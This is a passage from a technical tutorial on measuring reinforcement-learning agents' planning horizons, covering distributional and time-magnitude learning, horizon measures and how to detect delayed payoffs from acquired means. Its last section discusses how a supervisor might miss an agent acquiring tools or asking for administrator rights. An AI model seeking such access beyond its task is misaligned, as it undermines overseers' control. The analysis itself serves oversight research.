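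- θ ← θ + ατ if the target is higher than θ
- θ ← θ − α(1 − τ) if the target is lower

With τ = 0.9, upward steps are nine times as large as downward ones, so they balance when nine in ten targets are below θ. This method needs neither a grid nor a projection step.

*On Practical Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that C51 did much better than DQN on Atari games. But *A Comparative Analysis of Expected and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2019) observed that the evidence for such gains came largely from deep networks and that it was unclear whether simpler tasks benefit. C51 still picks the action with the highest average return, so its better scores don't show that the agent takes risk into account.

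The return distribution doesn't show when rewards arrive. The drone that flies up to the treasure chest is certain to get a return of 3.26, so its return distribution is a single spike at 3.26, which contains no more timing information than the value estimate did. Tano, Dayan and Pouget give an example with some randomness in *A Local Temporal Difference Code for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2020). An agent is equally likely to get one reward soon or a different reward T steps later. Moving the later reward one step closer and multiplying its size by γ leaves the return distribution unchanged.

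### A distribution at every delay

Tano, Dayan and Pouget were looking for a method that neurons could plausibly carry out. One existing theory of dopamine neurons needs a random sample from the next state's return distribution at every update, and each neuron would have to consult all the others to get one. Tano and colleagues use many ordinary temporal-difference learners instead, which don't communicate. Each has its own discount factor γ and its own threshold θ, and it replaces the reward with a signal f(r) that equals 1 if r is above θ and 0 otherwise. Its prediction error is

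δ = f(r) + γV(s′) − V(s)

The average of f(r) is the probability that the reward exceeds θ, so the value converges to

V(s) = Σ γᵗP(rₜ > θ)

For each threshold θ, the values have the same form as ordinary values at several discount factors, so the inversion that recovers a reward curve from ordinary values also gives the probability that the reward exceeds θ at each delay. The inversion still blurs distant delays. Subtracting the results for neighbouring thresholds gives the probability that the reward falls between them. Tano and colleagues use a smooth S-shaped signal instead of a sharp threshold, which also blurs the reward sizes a little.

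In one example, the agent receives either 2 or −2 at each of the first two steps and either 1 or −1 at each of the next two, always with equal probability. An ordinary reward curve would be zero at all four steps, but the method recovered smoothed versions of all four distributions.

A network can also forecast these probabilities directly, since "the reward is above 5" is an event, like the taxi's pickups. The forecasts would distinguish the two cases in which the expected reward at step 50 is 0.1. The certain gain has a 100% probability of being above 0.05 and a 0% probability of being above 5, while for the rare gain both probabilities are 1%.

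Having a distribution at each delay also makes the horizon easy to change. Tano and colleagues shortened a task partway through so that a late reward no longer arrived. Their method could give the new values immediately by leaving out the later terms, while a method that had learned only the return distribution had to relearn that distribution.

But the steps remain separate. The single prize and the repeated lottery have the same distribution at every step and differ only in how the steps are related, since no more prizes can follow the single one. Tano and colleagues point out that per-step distributions determine the distribution of the total if there is only one reward per episode, but not in general. They therefore add learners with a memory, which respond to the discounted sum of several consecutive rewards. For the lottery, their estimates would show a 1% chance of winning twice in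 two steps, which is impossible with the single prize. This requires on the order of N³ learners instead of N. With 20 settings each for threshold, discount factor and memory, there would be 8,000 learners instead of 20.

### Time and size in dopamine neurons

Time–magnitude reinforcement learning also predicts when rewards will come and how large they will be. Sousa developed the method in *Signatures and Consequences of Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2024) and tested for signs of it in mice. The work appeared in *Nature* in 2025, back to back with the mouse study by Masset and colleagues (Champalimaud Foundation, *Many Possible Futures*, 2025).

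The algorithm keeps a grid of values Vᵢⱼ, where i sets how optimistic a value is and j sets its discount factor. Each has the prediction error

δᵢⱼ = r + γⱼṼⱼ(s′) − Vᵢⱼ(s)

where Ṽⱼ(s′) is a random sample from the return distribution of the next state at discount factor γⱼ. The value then moves by αᵢ⁺δᵢⱼ if the error is positive and by αᵢ⁻δᵢⱼ if it is negative. When αᵢ⁺ is larger than αᵢ⁻, good surprises have more effect than bad ones and the value settles above the average. Because the steps are proportional to the error, the values converge to expectiles, which are related to the mean as quantiles are to the median.

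The agent also learns its discount factors. Each has a timescale τⱼ, with γⱼ = e^(−1/τⱼ). When a reward arrives t steps after the cue, τⱼ moves towards t, at one rate if t is longer than τⱼ and at another if t is shorter. The timescales therefore gather around the delays at which rewards arrive. This means the agent's discount horizon isn't listed in the designer's settings, and it can change whenever the environment does.

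Sousa analysed 43 dopamine neurons from six mice. Four odours predicted 4.5 microlitres of water after 0, 1.5, 3 or 6 seconds. A fifth predicted water after 3 seconds in an amount that varied from 1 to 8 microlitres and averaged 4.5. A curve of average rewards would be identical for the fifth odour and the one that predicted a fixed amount after 3 seconds.

The neurons differed in how steeply they discounted delay and in how strongly they reacted to good and bad surprises. Sousa decoded reward times by regularised inversion of the responses to each odour. To decode the amounts, Sousa first corrected the responses for each neuron's discounting, which had masked the differences in optimism. The amounts decoded at the odour were nearly identical to those decoded when the water arrived. The decoding at the odour used activity from 200 to 650 milliseconds after the odour began, so the information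 was present well before most of the rewards.

The resulting map of time against amount closely matched the true probabilities, but two choices made this easier. Sousa tuned the smoothing of the decoded times by eye to resemble the true distribution, which is impossible when an agent's expectations are unknown. Sousa also decoded time and amount separately and multiplied the results, which is valid only if the two are independent. They were independent in this task, but if an odour predicted either 1 microlitre after 1.5 seconds or 8 microlitres after 6 seconds, with equal probability, the same calculation would assign half the probability to combinations that never occur.

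Successful decoding also doesn't show how the neurons represent the distribution. Tano and colleagues applied a decoder designed for expectiles to simulated neurons that used their threshold signals, and the decoder recovered the reward sizes almost as well as the correct one did.

On trials when the mice began licking earlier, the decoded reward time was also earlier. Decoded amounts rose and fell with the rewards the mouse had recently received, but decoded times did not. These are correlations, so the mice may have used the dopamine signal to time their licking, or both may have reflected an expectation held elsewhere in the brain. Sousa thinks the dopamine responses derive from upstream value representations.

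The neurons also adapted to the task. After 200 trials, the experimenters stopped presenting the odour paired with either the longest or the shortest delay. Removing the longest delay lowered the neurons' discount factors, as the theory predicts. Removing the shortest should have raised them, but the change was not statistically significant.

Sousa used a simulation to show what an animal could gain from such a map. A mouse chooses between three patches of food:

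| Patch | Food | When |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | Steps 0 to 3 |
| 2 | 1 or 4 | Steps 0 to 3 |
| 3 | 4 | Steps 6 to 11 |

Patches 1 and 2 yield the same amount of food on average. If the mouse becomes hungry, so that the benefit of food grows with the square of the amount, patch 1 is worth 6.25 and patch 2 is worth (1 + 16)/2 = 8.5 before discounting. An agent with the full map can switch to patch 2 immediately. If dawn is near and there is less time to forage, it can discount the same map more steeply and avoid patch 3. An ordinary temporal-difference agent had to relearn its values after either change. An agent with a successor representation adapted to hunger immediately but had to relearn when the time available changed.

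The comparison slightly favors the new method because the successor representation used a single discount factor, even though versions with several exist. The task also involves just one choice. In a task with more choices, a hungrier agent would act differently at later ones too, so a map learned under the old policy would no longer describe its future.

### Mistaking caution for patience

Risk attitude and time preference can produce the same behaviour. Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, illustrate this with a grid on which an agent can head for one of six targets. All but one of the targets are gambles with two equally likely payoffs. The agent discounts either exponentially, with γ = 0.8, or hyperbolically, with weights 1/(1 + t). It may be neutral about risk or averse to it, in which case it scores a gamble with return G as

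−(1/β) log E[e^(−βG)]

A larger β gives bad outcomes more influence on the score. The six combinations of discounting and risk attitude lead to six different choices:

| Moves needed | Payoff | Agent that chooses it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 or 0 | Hyperbolic, risk-neutral |
| 4 | 70 or 0 | Exponential, risk-neutral |
| 6 | 40 or 10 | Exponential, β = 0.5 |
| 8 | 20 for certain | Exponential, β = 1.5 |
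| 10 | 70 or 20 | Hyperbolic, β = 0.5 |
| 12 | 40 or 30 | Hyperbolic, β = 1.5 |

With hyperbolic discounting, risk aversion alone moves the choice from the nearest target to the farthest. An observer who assumed these agents maximise average reward would conclude that the risk-averse one was far more patient, even though all three hyperbolic agents discount delay identically.

Risk aversion can also look like impatience. In a second task, an investor can pay for one goal halfway through or save for a more expensive one at the end. Moghimi and colleagues found that strongly risk-averse agents tended to pay for a goal as soon as they could afford it. Risk aversion can therefore make an agent look more or less patient than it is, depending on whether the safer option comes later or sooner.

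A cleaner test is to offer the agent guaranteed rewards at different delays. The formula above values a guaranteed return at its own amount, so risk aversion doesn't affect the choices, and they reveal only the discounting. Offering gambles of different spread at a single delay then reveals the agent's attitude to risk. The agent itself must see the guaranteed rewards as certain and the gambles as uncertain, which the per-step distributions can help to check.

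These distributions also help distinguish discounting from the risk of shutdown, which can lower a reward curve in the same way. A steady reward of 1 appears as 0.37 at a delay of 100 steps if γ = 0.99 or if the agent has a 1% chance of being shut down at each step. The distribution shows a 37% chance of receiving 1 for the agent at risk of shutdown, and a certain reward of 1, discounted to 0.37, for the other agent.

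For agents that discount hyperbolically, elapsed time also matters, because one more step of delay reduces a reward's value much less late in an episode than at the start. An agent that means to follow the preferences it had at the start must therefore act differently in the same state at different times. The hyperbolic agent of Fedus and colleagues instead treats every step as the start. Moghimi and colleagues tested that approach against one that keeps track of time on 50 Atari games. Keeping track of time gave higher scores in 39 of them, with a median improvement of 18%, and the advantage remained considerable when the other agent could also observe the elapsed time. For an agent that keeps track of time in this way, a discount horizon read at step 0 doesn't apply at step 100.

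Their Atari agent learns a return distribution for each of several discount factors and combines them quantile by quantile, which pairs the best outcomes at one discount factor with the best at another. Suppose an agent has an even chance of receiving 10 immediately or 200 four steps later. As before, the 200 counts for 1.62 at γ = 0.3 and 131.2 at γ = 0.9, so the best outcome is the 10 at γ = 0.3 and the 200 at γ = 0.9. Averaging each outcome's value across the two discount factors should give returns of 10 or 66.4. Combining quantiles instead gives 5.8 or 70.6, which has the right mean but too much spread, so a cautious agent would undervalue the gamble. Learning the joint distribution across discount factors would solve this, and Moghimi and colleagues leave some uses of that distribution to future work.

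### When the extra outputs are worth their cost

If an agent maximises average reward, the spread of outcomes doesn't affect which action it prefers, so an ordinary reward curve is enough to find its decision horizon. The spread is needed when the agent acts on another measure of its returns, such as a low quantile, because the averages then no longer determine its choices.

The spread is also useful when the reader of the curve cares about rare outcomes that the agent does not single out. A 1% chance of a very large payoff at a long delay might be the most important thing about an action. Gains and losses that cancel in the average might matter too. But a network with forty separate delays and 51 possible sizes at each would need 2,040 outputs per action, compared with 41 for an ordinary reward curve with a tail bin. Three well-chosen thresholds at each delay would need only 120 outputs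 and would usually be enough to tell whether a late reward is small and likely or large and rare. The forecasts for the highest threshold will usually be the least reliable, because rare events are hard to learn.

Per-step distributions don't show how outcomes at different steps depend on one another, however many thresholds are used. Suppose an agent has an even chance of finding a key at step 5, which earns 1 point, and the key opens a door at step 20, which earns 10. The per-step distributions show a 50% chance of 1 at step 5 and a 50% chance of 10 at step 20. They would be the same if the key were useless and a coin toss decided whether the door opened. In this example, the distribution of the undiscounted total would differ between the two cases, because the agent gets 0 or 11 if the door needs the key, but might also get 1 or 10 if it depends on the coin. With dozens of other rewards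 in the total, that difference could be impossible to see. Complete simulated runs preserve the dependence, because each run records whether the agent found the key and whether the door opened.

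## Turning a reward curve into a planning horizon

An agent has a separate reward curve for every action in every state, and each curve has an entry for every delay. To compare agents, people usually reduce these curves to a single number of steps. There are at least four ways to do this, and they can give very different numbers for the same agent.

### Four measures

Here qₜ is the discounted reward the agent expects at a delay of t steps, and V is the sum of qₜ over all delays.

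**Duration** is the average delay of the expected reward, as with a bond:

D = (0·q₀ + 1·q₁ + 2·q₂ + …)/V

It answers the question of how long the agent has to wait, on average, for the value it expects.

**The accrual delay** is the delay by which a given share p of the value has arrived:

Aₚ = the smallest t for which q₀ + … + qₜ ≥ pV

The usual shares of total reward are 50% and 90%. A small reward very far in the future can raise the duration a lot but has little effect on the time by which half the reward has arrived.

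**The forecast horizon** depends on whether the predictions are any good:

F = the largest k such that the agent's error is below the baseline's at every delay up to k

Here the error is the squared difference between predicted and actual reward, averaged over many situations. Unlike the air-pollution measure, this measure is not affected by isolated successes at longer delays.

**The decision horizon** needs a second action to compare with. Subtracting the curve for the alternative from the curve for the preferred action gives the difference curve, and Δₕ is the sum of its first h entries. Then

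H = the smallest h such that Δₕ, Δₕ₊₁, Δₕ₊₂ and so on are all positive

This is how much of the future the agent has to count to arrive at its choice and stick to it.

The drone's curves, at γ = 0.95, were 0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81 for flying down to the coins and 0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26 for flying up to the chest. The drone prefers down. The duration of that route is

(0.95 + 2 × 0.90 + 3 × 0.86 + 4 × 0.81)/3.52 = 2.4 steps

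Rewards up to a delay of 2 make up half of the value, and those up to a delay of 4 make up 90%. But the action "down" has the highest total as soon as the look-ahead includes the first coin, at a delay of 1, and it stays highest at every longer look-ahead. The decision horizon is therefore two rewards, counting the immediate reward as the first.

If the treasure is worth 5 points instead of 4, flying up is worth 4.07, so the drone flies up instead of down. With a shorter look-ahead it would still fly down, because the treasure has no effect until the look-ahead reaches a delay of 4.

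| | Chest worth 4: drone flies down | Chest worth 5: drone flies up |
|---|---|---|
| Duration of chosen route | 2.4 steps | 4 steps |
| Half of value arrives by | delay 2 | delay 4 |
| 90% of value arrives by | delay 4 | delay 4 |
| Decision horizon | 2 rewards (up to delay 1) | 5 rewards (up to delay 4) |

The forecast horizon is missing from the table because measuring it requires real flights to compare with the predictions. If the predictions are right, the drone can forecast all four steps in both cases. In the first case, it would make the same choice if it could forecast only one step. Being able to forecast far ahead therefore doesn't mean that the drone's choice depends on the later steps, and only the decision horizon measures that dependence.

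### Where the simple summaries break down

Duration and accrual delays only make sense if all the rewards have the same sign. In the fork from Samiei and colleagues, going right gives rewards of 0, 50 and −50, in that order. At γ = 0.9, the discounted entries are 0, 45 and −40.5, which add up to 4.5, so the duration is (45 − 81)/4.5, or −8 steps. A negative waiting time is obviously wrong, but with slightly different rewards the formula could give a plausible number that is just as meaningless. It is safer to calculate separate durations for the expected gains and the expected losses.

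A second problem is that γ alone can determine these measures. *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that if rewards have the same distribution at every step, the number of steps needed to capture a given share of the discounted total depends only on γ. At γ = 0.99, a steady reward gives a half-way point of 68 steps, a 90% point of 229 steps and a duration of γ/(1−γ), or 99 steps. An agent that has learned only the average reward per step would produce these numbers too. They are a useful baseline because a measured duration is informative only to the extent that it differs from 99 steps.

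The tail bin also causes trouble. For the forty-step Atari curves, it holds 67% of a steady reward's value, so the half-way point could be anywhere beyond step 39. Placing the whole tail at a delay of 40 steps gives the lowest possible duration, 33 steps, which is about a third of the true figure.

### Long decision horizons and close calls

Operations researchers know a good deal about the decision horizon because it determines how much of an endless problem they have to solve before they can act. *Turnpike Planning Horizons for a Markovian Decision Model* proves that in a discounted problem with finitely many states and actions, a long enough look-ahead always gives a first decision that is also best for the infinite future. Feinberg and He (2025), in *Properties of Turnpike Functions for Discounted Finite MDPs*, call the smallest such look-ahead the turnpike integer. A single turnpike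 integer covers every state, and its definition assumes that the agent re-plans its later actions for each look-ahead, whereas a reward curve keeps later behaviour fixed.

Feinberg and He show that the turnpike integer is no larger than the number of states when γ is small enough. But it can grow without limit near some values of γ where the best policy changes. In an example with a fixed policy, left gives a reward of 1 immediately, and right gives a reward of 0.1 per step forever, starting at the next step. Right is better if γ is above 10/11 (about 0.909).

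| γ | Preferred action | Decision horizon (rewards) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Right | 16 |
| 0.91 | Right | 49 |
| 0.9091 | Right | 97 |
| 0.909 | Left | 1 |

Changing γ by 0.0001 takes the decision horizon from 97 to 1, but this doesn't make the agent a hundred times more short-sighted. A very long decision horizon may only mean that the two actions are nearly equal in value, so reports should always include the size of the final difference between them.

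When two actions are exactly tied, there may be no horizon. *Solution and Forecast Horizons for Infinite Horizon Nonhomogeneous Markov Decision Processes* (Cheevaprawatdomrong, Schochetman and colleagues, 2005) describes someone selling an asset who receives an offer of 1 or 2 each period and pays a holding cost for every refusal. If the two offers are equally likely, γ is 0.9 and the holding cost is 0.35, then refusing a 1 is worth −0.35 + 0.9 × 1.5 = 1, the same as accepting it. A tiny change in the holding cost would break the tie whether it began in period 1,000 or period 1,000,000, so no finite amount of information about the future is enough to determine what to do today.

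A finite curve may be too short to establish a decision horizon even when one exists. Prat and colleagues test for this in energy storage by solving the scheduling problem twice, once with the store as empty as possible at the end of the window and once with it as full as possible. The window is long enough exactly when the two problems have solutions that leave the same amount of energy in the store at the end of the committed period.

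One can do something similar with a reward curve by filling in the unseen part with the best and then the worst rewards that the environment allows. Feinberg and He give the standard bound: rewards after the first h can change a value by at most γʰR/(1−γ), where R is the size of the largest reward. This makes the test strict. In an Atari game with rewards clipped to between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.99, later rewards could still overturn a 1-point lead at any point in the first 527 steps. The tail bin helps because it fixes the final totals, but the lead could still switch to the other action and back within it, so a forty-step curve shows only that H is at most 40 if no such switch occurs.

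### The same choices from near and far sight

An agent's actions may not reveal its planning horizon to outsiders who can't see its value estimates. At the fork, going left gives an immediate reward of 10, and going right is worth 50γ − 50γ². Right is therefore better only if γ(1−γ) is greater than 0.2, which means γ is between about 0.28 and 0.72, so an agent that goes left could have a γ below or above that range.

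Agents with γ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99 both go left, so the choice alone doesn't distinguish them. The first gives little weight to the 50 points, while the second gives weight to both the points and the loss that follows. Their discount horizons are 1.1 and 100 steps, and their decision horizons are one and three rewards.

The agent's choice at the other fork in the same paper shows whether its γ is high or low. There, left gives a reward of 10 now and right gives 200 four steps later, so an agent goes right if its γ is above 0.47. If an agent went left in the first fork, its γ must be above 0.72 if it goes right in the second and below 0.28 if it goes left again. But this inference requires the observer to know the rewards and to assume that the agent discounts exponentially and chooses the best action.

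Economists have studied the harder problem in which the observer doesn't know how much people value each outcome. In *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, Magnac and Thesmar (2002) model people who choose repeatedly from a fixed list of options, with tastes that vary randomly each time. Magnac and Thesmar prove that if the observer fixes the distribution of those random tastes and the value of one reference option, then for any discount factor, exactly one set of utilities for the remaining options reproduces the observed choices. This is true even for a discount factor of zero, so a careful planner and someone with no interest in the future can behave identically.

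Suppose a person in a two-period problem picks right over left 73% of the time, which in the standard model means that right is worth 1 unit more overall. Going right also leads to a second period worth 10 units more. With γ = 0, the person must enjoy going right 1 unit more than going left. With γ = 0.5, they must enjoy it 4 units less than going left, and with γ = 0.9, 8 units less. All three explanations fit the 73%, and more data on the same choice would not distinguish them.

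It does help to have something that changes the future payoff but not the present one. For instance, the price at which students expect to resell a textbook affects what they get later but not how useful the book is now. Abbring and Daljord (2020), in *Identifying the discount factor in dynamic discrete choice models*, prove that a restriction of this kind narrows the possible discount factors to a finite set, if values near 1 are excluded. Many researchers had assumed that it would leave only one. The fork illustrates how several can remain, since an agent that is exactly indifferent between its two branches could have a γ of 0.276 or 0.724. Abbring and Daljord show that in some problems, such as deciding when to stop, only one discount factor is possible. Combining several restrictions can also narrow the set, because the true discount factor has to satisfy all of them.

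Another way to narrow the possibilities is to observe several agents that have the same goal. Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, try to infer one shared reward function and a separate discount factor for each of several experts. They show that assuming the wrong discount factors can lead to a unique reward function that explains the behaviour perfectly but is wrong. In their experiments with more than two experts, though, only a small set of discount factors was compatible with any reward function. This is encouraging, but it depends heavily on the assumption that the experts share a reward function.

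Planning horizons are even harder to infer for agents that don't discount exponentially. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of buying a gym membership for −1, then exercising for −16, then enjoying the benefits for +30. With weights of 1/(1+t), the plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1 at the start, so the agent buys the membership. One step later, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so the agent goes home. An observer would infer a long horizon from the purchase alone but a short one from the second decision alone. Skalse and Abate prove that the behaviour of such agents alone generally doesn't contain enough information about the rewards to identify the right policy.

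Someone testing an AI system has an advantage over the economists because they can often change a late reward without changing anything else. They can offer the agent a choice between 10 points now and X points in 40 steps, and raise X until the agent switches to the later reward. The estimate of γ is then (10/X)^(1/40), which is about 0.99 if the agent switches at 15 points and about 0.973 if it switches at 30. The test is valid only if the agent has learned about each new X before choosing.

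### Learned weights over discount factors

Samiei and colleagues built an agent that learns a separate table of values for each of several discount factors. A small network takes the current state and assigns each table a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. The agent acts on the weighted average of the tables. If most of the weight goes to the table for γ = 0.992, for example, that might suggest, but does not establish, that the agent is looking about 128 steps ahead.

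They trained ten copies of the agent, from different random seeds, on three grid tasks in a row, with 4,000 episodes per task. In the first task, which involved gathering scattered rewards, the weights mostly went to the discount factors that had worked best for ordinary agents. In the second, which involved reaching a distant goal, this was true of all but two copies. The third task, Four Rooms, had a jackpot of 36 points that disappeared after 2,116 steps and eight small rewards of half a point each. Ordinary agents did best there with discount factors of 0.984 and 0.992, and nearly as well with 0.969. Four copies settled on one of these three, but five gave more weight to discount factors that had performed poorly. (The paper's counts add up to nine.)

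All ten copies still learned to collect the jackpot, even when an ordinary agent with the favoured discount factor failed to. So the weights were a poor guide to whether the agent would pursue a distant reward. Samiei and colleagues suggest that the mixture captures something about the task beyond the best discount factor.

A simpler explanation may be part of it. Values at high discount factors are often much larger, so a table with a small weight can still determine the choice. Suppose an agent can go left for 10 now or right for 200 four steps later, with 90% of the weight on γ = 0.3 and 10% on γ = 0.9. Going right is worth 0.9 × 1.62 + 0.1 × 131.2 = 14.6, which beats 10. The average γ is 0.36, and an agent using only that discount factor would go left. Multiplying each weight by the difference between the actions' values at that discount factor gives a better reading than the average.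 Here, γ = 0.3 contributes −7.5 and γ = 0.9 contributes +12.1, so the agent goes right because of the γ = 0.9 table.

The training target may also push the weights towards too low a discount factor when rewards are far away. The network learns its weights by reducing the temporal-difference error with no discounting. If a reward of 36 is 20 steps away, an accurate table for γ = 0.99 has an undiscounted error of about 0.3, because its values rise by 1% with each step towards the reward. The table for γ = 0.5 has an error of almost zero, because nearly all its values that far from the reward are close to zero. Samiei and colleagues prove that the weights find the best discount factor, but their proof assumes that the table for that discount factor has the smallest error.

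### Separating the agent from its environment

Every measure based on the reward curve depends on when the environment gives reward. The spacing of the peaks in the Atari curves, for example, reflects the games more than the agents. The same agent, with γ = 0.99, would have a duration of 5 in a room with a prize 5 steps away and 50 in a room with a prize 50 steps away. Reporting that an agent "has a planning horizon of 50 steps" without describing the room would be misleading.

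The environment can also influence the discount factor, because designers tune it to suit the task. When Samiei and colleagues reduced the number of rewards in each cluster from 20 to 2, higher discount factors worked better. When the task was to reach a goal instead of gathering rewards, the best discount horizons ranged from 32 to 512 steps. Two designers who used the same methods on different tasks would therefore build agents with different discount horizons.

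To compare two agents, one should put them in the same states with the same rewards. A better test moves a single reward through a range of delays, such as 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 steps, and lets each agent gain experience with every version. If the peak in an agent's curve follows the reward out to 40 steps and vanishes at 80, the limit probably comes from the agent. The same experiment can also test whether the agent chooses to pursue the reward, provided the reward grows with the delay to make up for discounting. Otherwise, the agent may stop pursuing it at long delays only because γ has made its discounted value too small.

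Agents may also act at different speeds, so horizons should be reported in units of time as well as steps. A horizon of 100 steps is ten seconds for a robot that acts ten times a second and more than three months for a system that acts once a day. Step length also affects an agent's choices, because a single action that lasts a hundredth of a second rarely changes much. *Action Gaps and Advantages in Continuous-Time Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, with bounded rewards, the difference between the return distributions of two actions shrinks to zero as the time each action lasts goes to zero.

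### When differences between actions get lost

Long horizons can make actions harder to tell apart. If a reward of 1 is ten steps away and a wrong turn adds two steps, the values of the right and wrong actions differ by γ¹⁰ − γ¹².

| γ | Discount horizon (steps) | Gap between the actions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.0007 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.066 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.018 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.002 |

The gap is small at γ = 0.5 because the prize is nearly worthless from so far away, and small at γ = 0.999 because a delay of two steps barely reduces its value. If the estimated gap is typically off by 0.01, the agent will usually turn the right way with the two middle discount factors and will be close to guessing with the other two.

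Lehnert, Laroche and van Seijen (2018), in *On Value Function Representation of Long Horizon Problems*, prove a limit on how much the values of different actions can differ. If rewards are never negative and the agent can get from any state to any other in at most D steps on average, the gap between the best and worst action in any state is at most 1 − γᴰ⁺¹ times the largest value. With D = 10, this is 69% at γ = 0.9, 10% at γ = 0.99 and 1% at γ = 0.999. The limit shrinks because the agent can always undo a mistake within about D steps, which is a small part of a long future. A network whose errors are proportional to the size of its values would therefore rank the actions less reliably as γ approaches 1.

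However, the effect depends on the environment. Lehnert and colleagues give an example in which a choice leads permanently to one of two end states, and the gap is the same for every γ. The drone with the 5-point chest is another exception, since its gap grows from 0.55 at γ = 0.95 to 1 at γ = 1.

To test the problem in practice, Lehnert and colleagues used a 5 × 5 grid where an agent collects fruit. They calculated the true values for all 1,386,375 possible states and trained networks on them, so no exploration was needed and no data was missing. Agents following these networks took far more steps than necessary at both low and high discount factors. A network with one hidden layer got worse quickly from about γ = 0.8, while one with two hidden layers worked over a much wider range. They think shrinking gaps are part of the cause but note the networks may also have been hard to train at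 extreme discount factors. Longer training and different learning rates made little difference.

Estimation error can therefore change the sign of the running total, and with it the decision horizon, especially at long look-aheads. If each entry in both curves has an independent error of 0.05, the difference between the two totals after h steps has a typical error of 0.05 × √(2h). For the drone, with five entries per route, this is 0.16. The final gap with the 4-point chest is 0.27, so about one estimate in twenty would rank the chest first, and the decision horizon would then be five rewards. Errors in the same direction at every delay would add up faster.

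### Reporting a horizon

A report should make clear which kind of horizon it gives and how easily the number could have been different. The following procedure covers the main points.

1. **Describe the curve.** State γ, the length of a step in seconds, the number of separate entries and the share of value in the tail bin. Say which policy the curve describes, and whether it comes from the agent itself or from a forecaster that someone trained later.
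2. **Choose the situations before looking at the curves.** A random sample of a few hundred states from ordinary runs shows what is typical. Report any states picked for their interesting behaviour separately. When comparing agents, use the same states and the same rewards for all of them.
3. **Start with the forecast horizon.** Name the baseline and give the error at each delay. Don't read anything into the entries beyond it.
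4. **Give the duration and the delays for half and 90% of the value.** Put the figures for a steady reward at the same γ next to them, and treat gains and losses separately.
5. **Give the decision horizon for the chosen action against the runner-up.** Include the final gap between the two, and say whether rewards in the tail bin could change the answer. Where the gap is smaller than its error, report a tie.
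6. **Show the uncertainty.** Train several forecasters from different random starts and recalculate everything for each. Resample whole episodes, because neighbouring states in one episode are too similar to count as independent. An interval is fine for the duration. The decision horizon can jump, so it is better to list how often each value came up: "two rewards in 19 of 20 runs, five in the other" is much more useful than an average of 2.15.

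## Finding payoffs that come late and through acquired means

If an agent makes a choice like paying for driving lessons, its difference curve (chosen action minus alternative) should start below zero and rise above it later. This shape is easy to look for, but many harmless choices have it too.

Towers and colleagues give a small example from Seaquest, an Atari game in which the player steers a submarine and shoots at targets. They compared firing with doing nothing in one position. The difference curve has one spike up and one spike down, then stays close to zero. Firing brings points soon, while an agent that waits will probably fire a moment later and get the same points then. (Their figure's caption labels the actions left and right, but their discussion is about firing and waiting.) Subtracting the curve for firing from the curve for waiting gives an early loss followed by an equal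 gain. At γ = 0.99, each step of delay reduces the value of the reward by about 1%, so the choice hardly matters.

### Fetching a tool

Suppose an agent has 50 steps left in a job, and ordinary work earns 1 per step. The agent could instead spend 10 steps fetching a tool, earning nothing, and then earn 1.5 per step for the remaining 40. Without discounting, the difference curve for fetching is −1 for 10 steps and then +0.5 for 40.

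The break-even horizon is the delay at which the running total of a difference curve turns from negative to positive. For the tool, it depends on γ:

| | γ = 1 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss while fetching | −10 | −9.6 | −8.0 |
| Gain from using the tool | +20 | +15.0 | +5.2 |
| Total | +10 | +5.4 | −2.8 |
| Break-even | step 30 | about step 34 | never |

An agent with γ = 0.99 fetches the tool, while one with γ = 0.95 keeps working. The choice changes at about γ = 0.971. A longer job would not change the choice at γ = 0.95, because even a tool that lasted forever would add only 6.0, against a loss of 8.0.

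The running total crosses zero only once here, so the break-even horizon at γ = 0.99 matches the decision horizon of 34 rewards. Over the first 20 steps, the running total is −5.2, which favours ordinary work. If an agent's predictions beat the baseline only for those steps and it fetches the tool anyway, it is relying on poor predictions for later steps or on something that the curve leaves out.

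Some running totals cross zero more than once. At the fork where left gives a reward of 10 and right gives 0, then 50, then −50, the running totals for right minus left at γ = 0.9 are −10, 35 and −5.5. Going right breaks even at the second reward but is still the worse choice overall, so a break-even horizon should be reported with the final total.

### The same shape without a tool

The drone that flies up to the 5-point chest has a difference curve of 0, −0.95, −0.90, −0.86 and +3.26, although it acquires nothing on the way. Any investment, or even just waiting, also gives a curve that is negative at first and positive later.

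The opposite mistake, which is more worrying for a supervisor, is to look only for early losses and miss the cases that have none. If the tool is within the agent's reach, the agent loses nothing by fetching it, and the difference curve is +0.5 from the first step. Similarly, an agent that asks for administrator rights may lose nothing by asking and benefit from them immediately.

### Removing the later use

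A more direct test is to make the acquired thing useless and see whether the gain disappears. Suppose the tool shed stands beside a second work site. The agent might earn 1.5 per step after the trip because of the tool, or because all work at that site pays 1.5. The original difference curve is the same either way, but two changes to the environment separate the explanations:

| Change | If the tool raises pay | If the site raises pay |
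|---|---|---|
| None | −1 for 10 steps, then +0.5 | −1 for 10 steps, then +0.5 |
| The tool no longer works | −1 for 10 steps, then 0 | −1 for 10 steps, then +0.5 |
| The agent already has the tool | −1.5 for 10 steps, then 0 | −1 for 10 steps, then +0.5 |

The change should affect only the later use. If the experimenter hides the tool instead of disabling it, the agent may spend extra steps searching, which alters the early part of the curve too.

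The agent also has to know about the change. As in the corridor, its stored values would not reflect the change until it had tried a broken tool, so before the test it needs experience with both working and broken tools and some way to tell them apart. Once it has learned that a tool is broken, it will stop fetching that tool, so the curve of interest is for an action it rejects. Forecasts for rejected actions can be far off, so it is safer to force the first trip in a simulator and average the rewards from many runs.

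### Splitting reward by source

Another approach is to record where each reward comes from. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, train a separate value for each type of reward, such as fuel costs and the landing bonus in a spacecraft simulation. They then subtract the values for one action from those for another, type by type. For the tool at γ = 0.99, this gives

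- ordinary work: −39.5
- work with the tool: +44.9

The total is still +5.4, but now we can see that work with the tool pays for the trip.

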